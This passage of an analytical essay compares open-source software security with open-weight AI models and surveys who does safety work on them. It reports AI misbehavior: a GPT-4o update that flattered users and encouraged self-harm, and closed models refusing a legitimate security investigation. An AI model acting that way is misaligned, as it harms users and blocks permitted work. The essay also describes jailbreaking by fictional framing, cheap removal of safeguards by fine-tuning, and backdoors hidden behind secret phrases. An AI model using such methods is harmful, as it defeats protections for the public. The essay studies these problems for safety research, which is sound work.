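If AI can find a flaw, it might also be able to check the report and write the fix, which would make the backlog temporary. A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft gives some support for automated sorting. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, or about 16 each. A maintainer can handle 16 good reports. It is an improvement for two rich companies to do the sorting instead of the projects,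 but somebody has to keep doing it for far more than six projects.

Checking findings before reporting them has also been slow for Anthropic. By November, the outside security firms it hired had reviewed 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate flaws, about a sixth. They had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through this process. Anthropic sent another 3,225 without outside review, sometimes because maintainers had asked for the raw findings.

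AI-written fixes are improving. In February 2026, Stenberg said that the patches AI proposed were never good. Anthropic's scanner, a free service according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026), now sends proposed fixes with its reports. By November, Stenberg found that a few of these fixes were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person still had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. One proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

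That last case shows why a maintainer can't merge such patches unread, and the xz backdoor is another reason to be careful with outside code. Still, reviewing a good patch takes less time than writing one, and a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, can quickly show whether a report is true. Stenberg says that AI has made reproducers easy to produce, and curl uses several AI tools to examine code before release. AI has made some of the later steps easier, but so far they still take much more work than finding flaws.

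### Will the wave pass?

Someone suggested to Stenberg that AI might follow the course of fuzzing, with a surge of discoveries that levels off within a few years, and there is good reason to expect this. Suppose a library contains 300 old flaws that current models can find, and its developers add 20 new ones a year. People will report the 300 quickly, but after that they can find only 20 a year, however many people search. If the developers run the same models before each release, they can catch many of those 20 themselves. Ozment and Schechter saw a similar but slower decline in OpenBSD's old code.

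However, a better model can find flaws that the current one misses, so the number of findable flaws may grow beyond 300 with each new model. Duplicates can also keep the number of reports high after the number of new flaws has fallen.

Curl's record has signs of both. The project fixed 18 vulnerabilities in the June release and 22 in October, so the total had not begun to fall. But Stenberg says in his slides that new findings tend to be less serious, and he complains that many now depend on combinations of settings that nobody would use. One would expect this if finders were running out of important flaws, though the high-severity flaw in September is a reason for caution. Stenberg thinks the wave will probably slow eventually, but in October he expected no decrease for several months.

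### Who pays for the repairs

Poireault counts at least five industry efforts to speed up open-source repairs, all begun within about two months in 2026. As in the Core Infrastructure Initiative, companies are pooling resources after a shock, but several organizers have their own customers or members to protect.

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Project Lightwell in May, backed by $5 billion. A Red Hat engineer said its mission was to meet the needs of the company's business customers when the package versions they use are at risk. Red Hat therefore has a direct commercial reason to pay for fixes. Other users benefit if Red Hat submits the fixes upstream and the maintainers accept them, but a fix that stays in Red Hat's own packages protects only the people who use those packages.

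Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, started Athena in June. Its security chief said banks had told the company that AI let them find vulnerabilities "they are not equipped to fix". The Linux Foundation's forum for the finance sector set up the sector's own effort, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, the same month. These large users have money and now know they have a problem, a combination missing among OpenSSL's users before Heartbleed. The Linux Foundation itself announced Akrites at the end of June, and the chipmaker NVIDIA followed in July with the Open Secure AI Alliance.

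AI companies have offered help mainly in the form of their own products. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched Patch the Planet in June. In August, Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a Defender Advantage Fund, according to TNW (2026). The fund's grants cover patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work, and finding designs that rule out whole kinds of attack. In cash, $35 million would pay about 230 engineers $150,000 each for a year. The credits instead pay for the use of Anthropic's models. They help maintainers who have time to check the results, but they don't pay anyone for that time. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, the OpenSSF's funding program, to help maintainers process reports.

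The US government's program, Gold Eagle, began in July. It is meant to be a clearinghouse that receives vulnerability reports and coordinates patches for open-source software and critical infrastructure. The Treasury, the Defense Department, the cybersecurity agency CISA and private companies are taking part. A single place for reports could spare maintainers many duplicates, since someone would notice when ten researchers had found the same flaw. The White House said it would use the government's "existing authorities and resources", which does not suggest much new money for maintainers.

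Curl gained two sponsors in the spring of 2026, each giving $1,000 a month, for a total of $24,000 a year. At $150,000 per engineer, the one and a half people in the illustration would cost $225,000.

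## Where open-weight models differ from open-source code

Several companies that promised in 2026 to help repair open-source software, including IBM, NVIDIA and OpenAI, also signed a public letter in favor of open-weight AI models. Supporters of these models often argue that outsiders made open-source code more secure by checking it and will do the same for open-weight models.

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it responds to a request. The developer sets them by training the model on vast amounts of text. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. As safeguards, developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add a filter that blocks such requests or the answers to them.

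### The argument from precedent

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compared open models with Linux in July 2024, when the company released a new version of its Llama model. Linux had outperformed and replaced many closed versions of Unix, an older operating system, and Zuckerberg expected open models to overtake closed ones likewise. He also argued that open models would be safer than closed ones, which is a stronger claim than that their benefits outweigh their risks. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) examines his case.

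He now holds a narrower view. In July 2025 he wrote that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 he returned to the precedent in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that widely used open-source software has turned out to be safer because more people can find its flaws, strengthen it and install new versions. He promised that Meta would publish some models again.

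A month later, Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of its new Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it published Muse Spark Open but kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). If publication reliably made models safer, security would be a reason to publish the strongest one.

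Most of Zuckerberg's 2026 case for safety rests on a different idea, a balance of power in which everyone has a capable AI and none dominates. The history of software security has little bearing on that. One passage does resemble the many-eyes claim. In it, he predicts that once billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" personal AI agents, developers will have solved the problem of making agents serve their users. But people can also scrutinize a closed agent by using it, and they will mostly notice faults that inconvenience them.

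Other supporters rely more heavily on the open-source precedent. Microsoft's public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that signed it, and Tom's Hardware lists Meta and the French developer Mistral among the signatories that already publish weights. Three days later, the Linux Foundation published *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), which states that "Transparency has repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity." This claim goes further than the statistical studies support, since Schryen's comparison of open and closed packages found no significant difference. The foundation concedes that nobody controls weights after their release and that modified versions can be hard to trace. In response, it proposes strengthening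 the open community so that more people can examine models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

The argument needs four premises:

1. Outsiders will examine the model.
2. They can recognize its faults.
3. They can repair them.
4. The repairs will reach the people who use the model.

Zuckerberg describes people identifying vulnerabilities in software, hardening the systems and upgrading, which covers nearly all of the security work volunteers do. The claim that they can do the same with a model still needs evidence.

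### A leak and a recipe

Heartbleed, a missing length check in OpenSSL, is an example of a software flaw. An example of a model fault would be a model refusing to explain how to make a poison but giving the recipe when the user asks for it as a scene in a novel.

| Step | Heartbleed | The poison recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Anyone can read the lines that copy memory | Nobody can find the fault by reading the weights, so people try out requests |
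| Recognize | The server sends data it should never send | Someone judges whether the answer is dangerous |
| Report | The finder tells OpenSSL's maintainers | The finder tells the developer, unless the finder wants the recipe |
| Triage | One false request confirms the flaw | Someone estimates how often the model fails and how much the answer helps a poisoner |
| Fix | A few lines reject every false length | The developer trains the model further, which may change other answers |
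| Release | The maintainers publish a new version | The developer publishes new weights |
| Install | Site operators update to protect themselves | Honest users may update, but a poisoner keeps the old copy |

### Testing what nobody can read

Equipment is a bigger obstacle to volunteer security work on AI models than lack of interest, since many people are curious about the models and tricking one is more entertaining than auditing a compression library. Any laptop can display OpenSSL's source code, but running a model can take far more memory. A weight takes up two bytes in a common format, so Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights, needs about 60 gigabytes, which fits on an expensive desktop computer. Mistral's Large 4, which Kitson describes as a trillion-parameter model, would need about two terabytes in the same format. Researchers can compress a model or rent the hardware,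 but the largest models still have the fewest outsiders who can experiment on them.

A programmer can see from a line of source code what the computer will do, but a single weight has no meaning by itself because each answer depends on billions of them together. Someone reading Glimmer's weights at one number per second would need about 950 years and would learn very little. Researchers have traced some behaviors to patterns inside models, but nobody can inspect the weights and list every wording that gets past a refusal. In this respect, weights are more like the compressed test files in xz, which were public but which no person could read, than like OpenSSL's source code.

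Outsiders therefore send requests and examine the answers, and having more people does help here. The detection formula applies again, with attempts in place of readers. If one rewording in 10,000 gets past the refusal, 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and 30,000 have about a 95% chance.

Finding no failures is much less informative. If the model fails on one rewording in 1,000, 3,000 random tests still have a 5% chance of finding no failures. At that failure rate, a million such requests would produce about 1,000 recipes. OpenSSL's fix, in contrast, checks the stated length against the actual data every time, so one competent reader can see that it handles all 65,536 possible values. Testing a model's answers does not give the same assurance about untried wordings.

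### When people disagree about the fault

The TLS heartbeat feature behind the Heartbleed bug had a published technical standard, and no honest user wanted servers to leak passwords. Models rarely have such a clear specification. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) calls harmfulness inherently contextual. A description of a poison may help a murderer, a toxicologist or a novelist, and the model usually can't verify which of them is asking.

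Cybersecurity is even harder because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, ran into this problem while investigating an attack on its own systems in 2026. According to The Next Web, the attack logs contained working exploit code, and closed models' safeguards, meant to protect the public, blocked the investigation because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face used an open model instead.

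Some disagreements concern values. Zuckerberg complains that a leading model refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. He wants agents to share their user's goals, within legal and safety limits, rather than the goals of the company that made them. Another developer may train its model to follow a common set of principles. If an outsider reports that a model helped with something objectionable, a developer with Zuckerberg's view may reply that the model behaved as intended.

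People who modify open-weight models can even work in opposite directions. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, treating refusals as a bug. Raymond expected that the fix for a problem would be obvious to someone, but with models, two people may each see an obvious fix that would undo the other's work.

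### Repair without the training data

After Heartbleed, anyone could look up who wrote the faulty lines, who reviewed them and when they entered the project. A model's behavior has no such record. Nobel and colleagues give the example of models that overuse the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text, but outsiders without access to that text can only guess. The poison recipe is also hard to trace. The model may have learned to accept fictional framing from novels, from examples of helpful answers or because of gaps in its refusal training, and each cause needs a different fix.

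Without the training data, outsiders can fine-tune the existing weights, but they also can't retrain the model from the start with the harmful material removed. This is one reason Nobel and colleagues avoid the term "open-source AI". The standard definition of open source requires code in the form programmers prefer for making changes. Llama 3.2 did not meet that requirement, and its license also listed forbidden uses and excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source license that removes those legal restrictions but doesn't give outsiders the training data.

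Suppose an outsider fine-tunes a model so that it no longer gives a dangerous recipe. In an open-source project, an outsider would send a fix to the maintainers as a pull request, a proposed change they can read and merge. Intel and AMD improve Linux this way. Nobel and colleagues consider this process impossible for open-weight models because nobody can confidently predict what a proposed change will do.

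An outsider can help improve an open-weight model by sending the developer examples of failures to use in the next round of training. But the developer can't review altered weights as a maintainer reviews a patch. Fine-tuning may change billions of numbers slightly, and comparing the old and new weights doesn't reveal which answers have changed, so the developer would have to test the whole model again. The contributor might also have hidden a backdoor, such as harmful behavior that appears only after a secret phrase. After the xz backdoor, developers have reason to hesitate before accepting altered weights from a stranger.

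An outsider who repairs an open-weight model can publish the repaired version separately. That helps people who find it and trust it, but the original stays unchanged, and someone has to redo the repair whenever the developer releases a new version. Companies that modify the Linux kernel send their changes upstream partly to avoid this repeated work.

A repair is much easier to undo in an open-weight model. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of dismantling a model's safeguards at less than $200. Casper and colleagues report that even safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning have withstood only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, when people other than their inventors attacked them. They add that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A poisoner who has the weights therefore doesn't need the trick with the novel, and correcting it protects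 mainly against people who lack the skill or patience to fine-tune.

### Attackers don't install updates

The largest difference is at the last step, installing the correction. Operators who installed OpenSSL's correction protected their own sites, so they all had a reason to update. Many were slow, but researchers persuaded more of them to update by sending reminders. With the poison recipe, the person who most needs to install the correction is the one who wants the recipe, so reminders won't help.

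A developer can fix a closed model without its users' cooperation. Casper and colleagues contrast two models from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. When outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a better version or stop distributing the model, but existing copies would keep working.

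Licenses are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese organizations used Meta's models for military purposes although the license prohibited it. It also describes research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. A company could install a corrected model, adapt it to its own business and lose the correction without knowing.

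Raymond's advice to "release early, release often" worked for Linux because users replaced each flawed version with the next one. But if flawed weights stay in circulation for good, finding a fault before publication is far more useful than finding it afterwards. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend releasing models in stages, giving access to selected testers or through the developer's own servers before anyone can download the weights. This lets outsiders look for faults while the developer can still withdraw the model.

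However, the objection about updates applies only to misuse. If a model gives its user bad medical advice or leaks the user's files to a criminal, the user is the victim and wants the fix. For these faults, the last premise holds about as well as it does for software.

### What outsiders gain from open weights

Open weights allow experiments that closed developers forbid or restrict. A researcher can remove a model's safeguards to find out what a criminal could get from it, or record what happens inside the model while it answers. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used it for similar work, but the developer decides what they may try. Developers cannot recall a downloaded model, so it also stays the same for years and others can repeat an experiment exactly.

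These experiments fill a gap, because Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Outsiders can run that test on all the others. Casper and colleagues also credit the publication of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time. So the evidence for the first two premises is fairly good, at least for faults that most people agree are faults.

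Repair becomes more realistic when developers also publish the training data. Casper and colleagues describe a method that removes documents about biological threats before training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the resulting models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning because they had never learned the material. An outside team with the data could copy this approach, but it would have to pay to train a new model.

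The filtering discarded many harmless documents, and a model trained without the filtered material could still answer questions about it when someone supplied a textbook or scientific paper. Filtering also seems to work for removing whole fields of science but not for teaching habits such as refusing harmful requests. Outsiders could probably use it to make a model ignorant of poisons, though the model would then be less useful to toxicologists.

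Part of an AI system is ordinary software, and the open-source precedent applies directly to that part. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides AI into eight components, including data, weights, source code and the application built around the model, each of which can be more or less open. The Linux Foundation makes a similar point about agents, which combine a model with a "harness", the code that lets the model use tools and act. People can read the harness code, agree on what it should do, and merge corrections upstream. NVIDIA has published NOOA, a framework meant to make agents easier to test, trace and audit.

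People can share filters in the same way. A bank that runs an open-weight model can add a public filter, report what it misses and receive an improved version. But the poisoner will leave the filter off, which Casper and colleagues call trivial for anyone with access to the model. Shared tools help the many people who want a safe system.

### Which faults would companies pay to fix?

Companies pay for much of the work on Linux because its flaws and missing features hurt their own business. If they treat open-weight models the same way, we would expect them to pay for safety work where a model's flaws hurt their business, but nobody has yet measured whether this holds.

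Companies such as Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash have used Llama for tasks like customer service, document review and writing code, according to Nobel and colleagues. The faults that matter most to such a company are those in its own copy:

| Fault | Who bears most of the harm | Paid work to expect from companies using the model |
|---|---|---|
| An agent obeys instructions that a criminal hid in an email | The company running the agent | Much |
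| The model gives customers wrong answers | The company and its customers | Much |
| The model refuses legitimate work | The company | Much, including work that weakens refusals |
| The company's chatbot gives out a poison recipe | The company's reputation, and possibly a victim | Some, mostly filters for its own service |
| A stranger uses another copy to write malware or make sexual images of children | People with no connection to the company | Little |

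The third row complicates the argument from precedent. Hugging Face had good reason to want a model that would examine exploit code, and other companies will pay for similar changes to models. When they share the results, they contribute to the open model as open-source developers usually do, but the same changes may help attackers.

The comparison with Linux fails in the last row. A flaw in the kernel is present in every copy, including those used by Google and Meta, so when these companies protect themselves they also protect others. But a company that uses a model for customer service loses nothing when a criminal misuses a separate copy. For example, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic sexual images of children.

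Joint funds, which eased the shortage at OpenSSL, would not close this gap. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and prevents $20 million in harm. If that harm would fall equally on 50 companies that use the model, each would lose $400,000 without the safeguard. None would buy it alone, but they could split the price and pay only $20,000 each. Now suppose 99% of the harm falls on other people. The safeguard would then save the 50 companies a total of $200,000, a fifth of its price, so they would have no business reason to buy it even together.

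Company announcements so far are consistent with the prediction. The Open Secure AI Alliance includes DoorDash, Capital One, Siemens and many other firms that can use AI agents in their own operations. Its stated purpose is to find and fix vulnerabilities in AI software, and NOOA helps a company keep track of its own agents. But a founding announcement is weak evidence of what the alliance will do later, and NVIDIA has commercial reasons to promote these models because it sells the chips that run them.

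Companies that publish models have different incentives from companies that use them. A scandal can damage a developer's reputation even when someone else caused it, and the developer may also face legal penalties. Kitson explains that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose "systemic" risks, in which case all the rules apply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Such penalties give developers a reason to pay for safeguards before release, when they can still choose what to publish. After release, the most likely sponsors of work against misuse are governments and charities, because they can act on behalf of victims who never chose to use the model.

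## Who has done safety work on open-weight models so far

Companies that use open-weight models have little commercial reason to pay for work to prevent misuse, so it depends largely on developers, governments, charities and volunteers. Hugging Face keeps public records of who works on the models it hosts. Papers, contests and shared tools show more directly who has tried to make the models safer, but they cover far fewer people.

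### Mostly one person per model

For *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), Osborne, Ding and Kirk collected the records of 348,181 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2023. Each repository holds a model's weights and documentation and, like a software repository, records commits. The researchers removed automated accounts, merged usernames that seemed to belong to the same person, and treated two developers as collaborators if both had committed to the same repository.

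By this measure, developers collaborated very little. Of the repositories, 87% had a single contributor, and 89% of roughly 100,000 developers had never shared a repository with anyone else. In the previous 30 days, 71% of the models had no downloads, while 1% of the models accounted for 99% of all downloads.

Many of these models are probably experiments that nobody else needs, and Osborne and colleagues point out that individuals also develop most open-source software projects. Comparing the most active projects is fairer. BLOOM had 18 committers, the most of any model, whereas more than 2,000 developers contributed to a single Linux kernel release in 2025.

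Even that comparison undercounts the people behind BLOOM. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,000 people took part in BigScience, the project that created it, so the repository recorded less than 2% of them. Hugging Face coordinated the project, and the French government subsidized its time on a supercomputer. The contributors came from some 250 organizations, and a few may have been working on their employers' time. Although BigScience set out to build a model rather than repair one, it is good evidence that volunteers will join such work in large numbers when someone else provides the equipment and organization.

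Keeping contributors is harder than attracting them. Linåker and colleagues cite research that describes developers on Hugging Face as "nomadic" because they gather around a new model and soon leave for the next one. Bug bounty hunters on HackerOne behaved similarly. Copies of an old model keep working, so its faults can remain in use after the people who might have found them have lost interest.

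*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models up to August 2025. In the last year of that data, models made by individuals with no listed affiliation accounted for 34% of downloads of new models. Much of the recent growth came from people and groups who compress or adapt other developers' models. Individuals therefore do a lot of work on open-weight models, but download counts don't show how much of it concerns safety or whether anyone paid for it. The study also found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, which leaves outsiders fewer chances to attempt repairs that need the data.

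### Safety in discussions and documentation

Users seldom raise safety in public discussions of these models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face and labeled them by topic. Only four threads concerned bias or content moderation, compared with 137 about access and licensing. At the same rates, the full set of 3,630 usable threads would contain about 25 on bias or moderation.

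The study excluded models whose discussions were mainly political, which probably removed some arguments about bias. Someone who finds a dangerous answer may also prefer to tell the developer privately. But four threads would be surprisingly few if many people were checking these models for safety and discussing their findings on the models' own pages.

Documentation mentions safety somewhat more often. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected models that others had derived from six popular base models. They searched the models' documentation for keywords about fine-tuning and safety, then had an AI model judge whether the remaining documents explicitly described safety aims or measures.

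| Base models | Derivatives collected | Documentation mentions safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models with 1 to 2 billion weights | 2,688 | 147 | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 3,353 | 324 | 9.7% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion weights | 132 | 12 | 9.1% |

The overall share is 7.8%, which could overstate or understate the share of derivatives that someone made safer. A "yes" could include a document announcing that the model would refuse less, and some people may have tested their models carefully without writing about it. Community effort also goes into removing safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026.

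### Research teams

The method of filtering out documents about biological threats before training comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Three of the ten authors worked at EleutherAI and seven at the UK government's AI Security Institute; two of those seven were also at Oxford. EleutherAI began as a grassroots group on Discord, so the project has some roots in volunteer work. The affiliations don't show who paid for each person's time, but the government researchers, at least, were probably doing their jobs.

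Most hobbyists would not have had the equipment for this project. Filtering the documents took 80 of Nvidia's H100 processors about a day and a half. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, that step alone would cost nearly $6,000. The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. It published the code, data and models, so other researchers can compare models that differ mainly in their training data without paying to train their own.

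The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, over ten times as many as the older safeguards in the comparison. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, also considered filtering promising but described safeguards for open-weight models overall as "immature". Casper and colleagues report that a different version of filtering did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. The method needs more tests by people who did not help invent it. Five of the people who wrote *Deep Ignorance* also wrote the later assessment by Casper and colleagues, and Casper was in the writing group for the international report.

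Casper and colleagues cite two examples of independent safety work made possible by the release of DeepSeek's R1, one by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and one by Zhou and coauthors. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company engaged the biosecurity group SecureBio to compare gpt-oss-120b with a version of R1 on tasks relevant to biological weapons.

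SecureBio tested a copy of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned for misuse. The altered copy generally did better than the unmodified R1 but was less reliable than OpenAI's closed o3 models. OpenAI's own follow-up found that two newer open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had since caught up with it. Such comparisons help a developer judge how much danger a release would add beyond that of models anyone can already download. OpenAI had a reason to pay for this work because it had a product to release, but neither it nor SecureBio had any reason to repair R1.

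Han and Takahashi did attempt a repair. They work at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, so this was again institutional research. Their patch is a small file that strengthens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They calculate it once from an official model and can then attach it to many derivatives of that model without further training.

Eight relatives of a small Llama model scored an average of 4.9 points below the official version on safety, and the patch raised their average by 8.5 points. One of the eight was Meta's own model before safety training. The other seven averaged 3.1 points below the official version, so ordinary fine-tuning had lowered safety by less than the 4.9-point average. A second family of models had no average loss of safety to repair, and the patch brought a sharper trade-off between preventing misuse and staying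 useful in that family. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch withstands an attacker who adapts to it or has access to the weights.

Their sample also included what may be a hobbyist's safety work, a small Llama derivative trained on a public content-safety dataset. It scored 14 points below Meta's official version, while Meta's model without safety training scored 17 points below. The similar scores suggest that the maker started from the model without safety training. If so, the extra training helped a little, but Meta's official version was still the safer choice.

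### Six hundred teams and ten prizes

The best evidence of unpaid safety testing comes from a contest OpenAI announced on August 5, 2025, the day it released gpt-oss. It invited the public to look for unknown faults in the smaller version, gpt-oss-20b. Turkmenportal reported that teams of up to five people had 21 days to enter and that ten winning teams would receive $50,000 each. *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, puts the turnout at more than 5,900 participants and 600 entries. Six hundred teams of five would include only 3,000 people, so many of those who signed up probably submitted nothing.

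About 590 teams worked without winning any money. If each of the 600 teams spent 40 hours on its entry, the contest produced 24,000 hours of testing, or about twelve years of full-time work. The prize money works out to roughly $21 an hour, less than most companies would have to pay qualified testers.

However, a team that wins no prize may still be doing the work as part of its job. The Munich center's team, which finished in the top 20, came from a university research group, where finding such faults can lead to a publication. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, sells software for managing AI risks and used the result to promote it. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the blogger ndurner reports receiving an honorable mention for work that built on their own earlier research, apparently as an individual. Without a breakdown of the entrants, nobody can say which of these three was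 most typical.

The organizers had to pay for triage as well as prizes. Each team could submit up to five issues, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so 600 teams could have submitted 3,000. Experts from OpenAI and other laboratories judged the submissions, while curl's maintainers had to do the same kind of work without a panel to help them.

The contest ended with a workshop where the winners and others presented their findings, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (2025) cites the contest and examines the model in a language with little training text. A large company's own testers could easily overlook flaws in such a language, so the paper illustrates Raymond's point that a varied crowd finds more problems.

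People were already downloading the weights when the contest opened, so its findings could mainly be used to warn users and improve later models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, saw the contest as part of a change in how developers evaluate models while releasing products rapidly.

### Shared tools and company money

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is the organization most like the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes it as a $27 million nonprofit formed by OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. It develops free software that websites can use to detect and handle harmful content.

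ROOST and OpenAI worked together for months on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that sorts content according to rules its user writes. Their work included finding out what developers needed, testing the model and writing instructions. ROOST then set up a community for discussing and improving such models. In that community, OpenAI later published safety rules for teenage users and invited outsiders to add to them.

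Some outsiders have taken part. ROOST describes a hackathon that followed the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, and some of the work there may have been unpaid. In 2026 ROOST released the first full version of Coop, its child-safety software, and began a partnership with the Canadian research institute Mila. The companies Musubi and Zentropi added their own models to the community. In November ROOST announced independent research into how accurately existing tools detect images of child sexual abuse.

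These projects fit the expectation that companies will pay for safety work that protects their own services. Discord and Roblox have many young users and would need such filters even if no open-weight models existed. Sharing the tools benefits the public by letting smaller sites use them, but it does little about misuse of privately run models.

### What the public record misses

The number of model repositories, like the kernel's commit counts, is a poor measure of hours worked. Someone who spends every weekend testing other people's models may never create a repository.

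Papers and announcements probably overstate the share of safety work that institutions do. Academics need to publish, and their papers list their employers. A hobbyist who sends a developer ten dangerous answers from its model may leave no public record.

Companies' private testing is missing as well. A bank might spend months checking an open-weight model before using it, and it has little reason to tell competitors or criminals what it found. If the bank reports the faults to the developer, other users may benefit without ever hearing about the testing, but if it only adjusts its own copy, nobody else benefits.

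### How to count the volunteers

Nobody appears to have published a count of volunteer safety labor on open-weight models, or a survey of the volunteers like those done of open-source contributors. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run open-weight models, notes that little is known about how ordinary users help sustain these communities.

Estimates of volunteer safety work on open-weight models vary widely with the share of contributors assumed to do it. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) identified 90,351 contributors to 505,277 language models on Hugging Face in December 2025. If 2% of them each gave one unpaid hour a week to safety, their work would equal about 45 full-time jobs. If only 0.2% did, it would equal four or five.

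A count of the people doing this work could start with a sample of models, giving extra weight to the few that people use. It would also need to include contest entrants, contributors to shared tools and forum members, because many testers never publish a model. Researchers could then sort public contributions by step, such as testing, reporting or repair, and separate work that strengthens safeguards from work that weakens them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped which models derive from which among 1.86 million on Hugging Face. Researchers could use the same kind of map to check whether other people adopted a repair.

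Finding out who paid for the work is harder. Osborne and colleagues could not get information about users' employers through Hugging Face's public data service. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared 66,909 models across groups of contributors with different affiliations, so researchers can sort contributors to some extent. But affiliation doesn't always show who paid, since an engineer at Google may test models at home and a student with no listed employer may have a grant. Researchers would have to ask people how many hours they spent on each kind of safety work in a recent week, who paid for those hours and who paid for the computing.

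Few Hugging Face contributors may answer a survey about safety work. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* reports 35 replies from 592 contributors invited, out of 5,981 with public email addresses. With 35 replies, an estimate of the share who do unpaid safety work could be off by up to 17 percentage points in either direction, even if the people who replied were typical. Reducing that to five points would take about 385 replies. At the same response rate, researchers would have to invite about 6,500 people, more than the number with public addresses. Hugging Face could reach many more by sending the questionnaire to its own users.

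Two separate searches could help estimate how many people both had missed. Suppose one search finds A volunteers, another finds B, and m people are on both lists. If appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other, the total is about

A × B / m.

With lists of 200 and 150 people and 30 names in common, the estimate is 1,000 people, because the first search found a fifth of the second list and so probably found about a fifth of everyone. Very active volunteers are likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low, and the method can't account for people whose work leaves no public trace. Covering companies would require a separate, confidential survey. They might report the hours they spent testing open-weight models if they did not have to disclose what they found.
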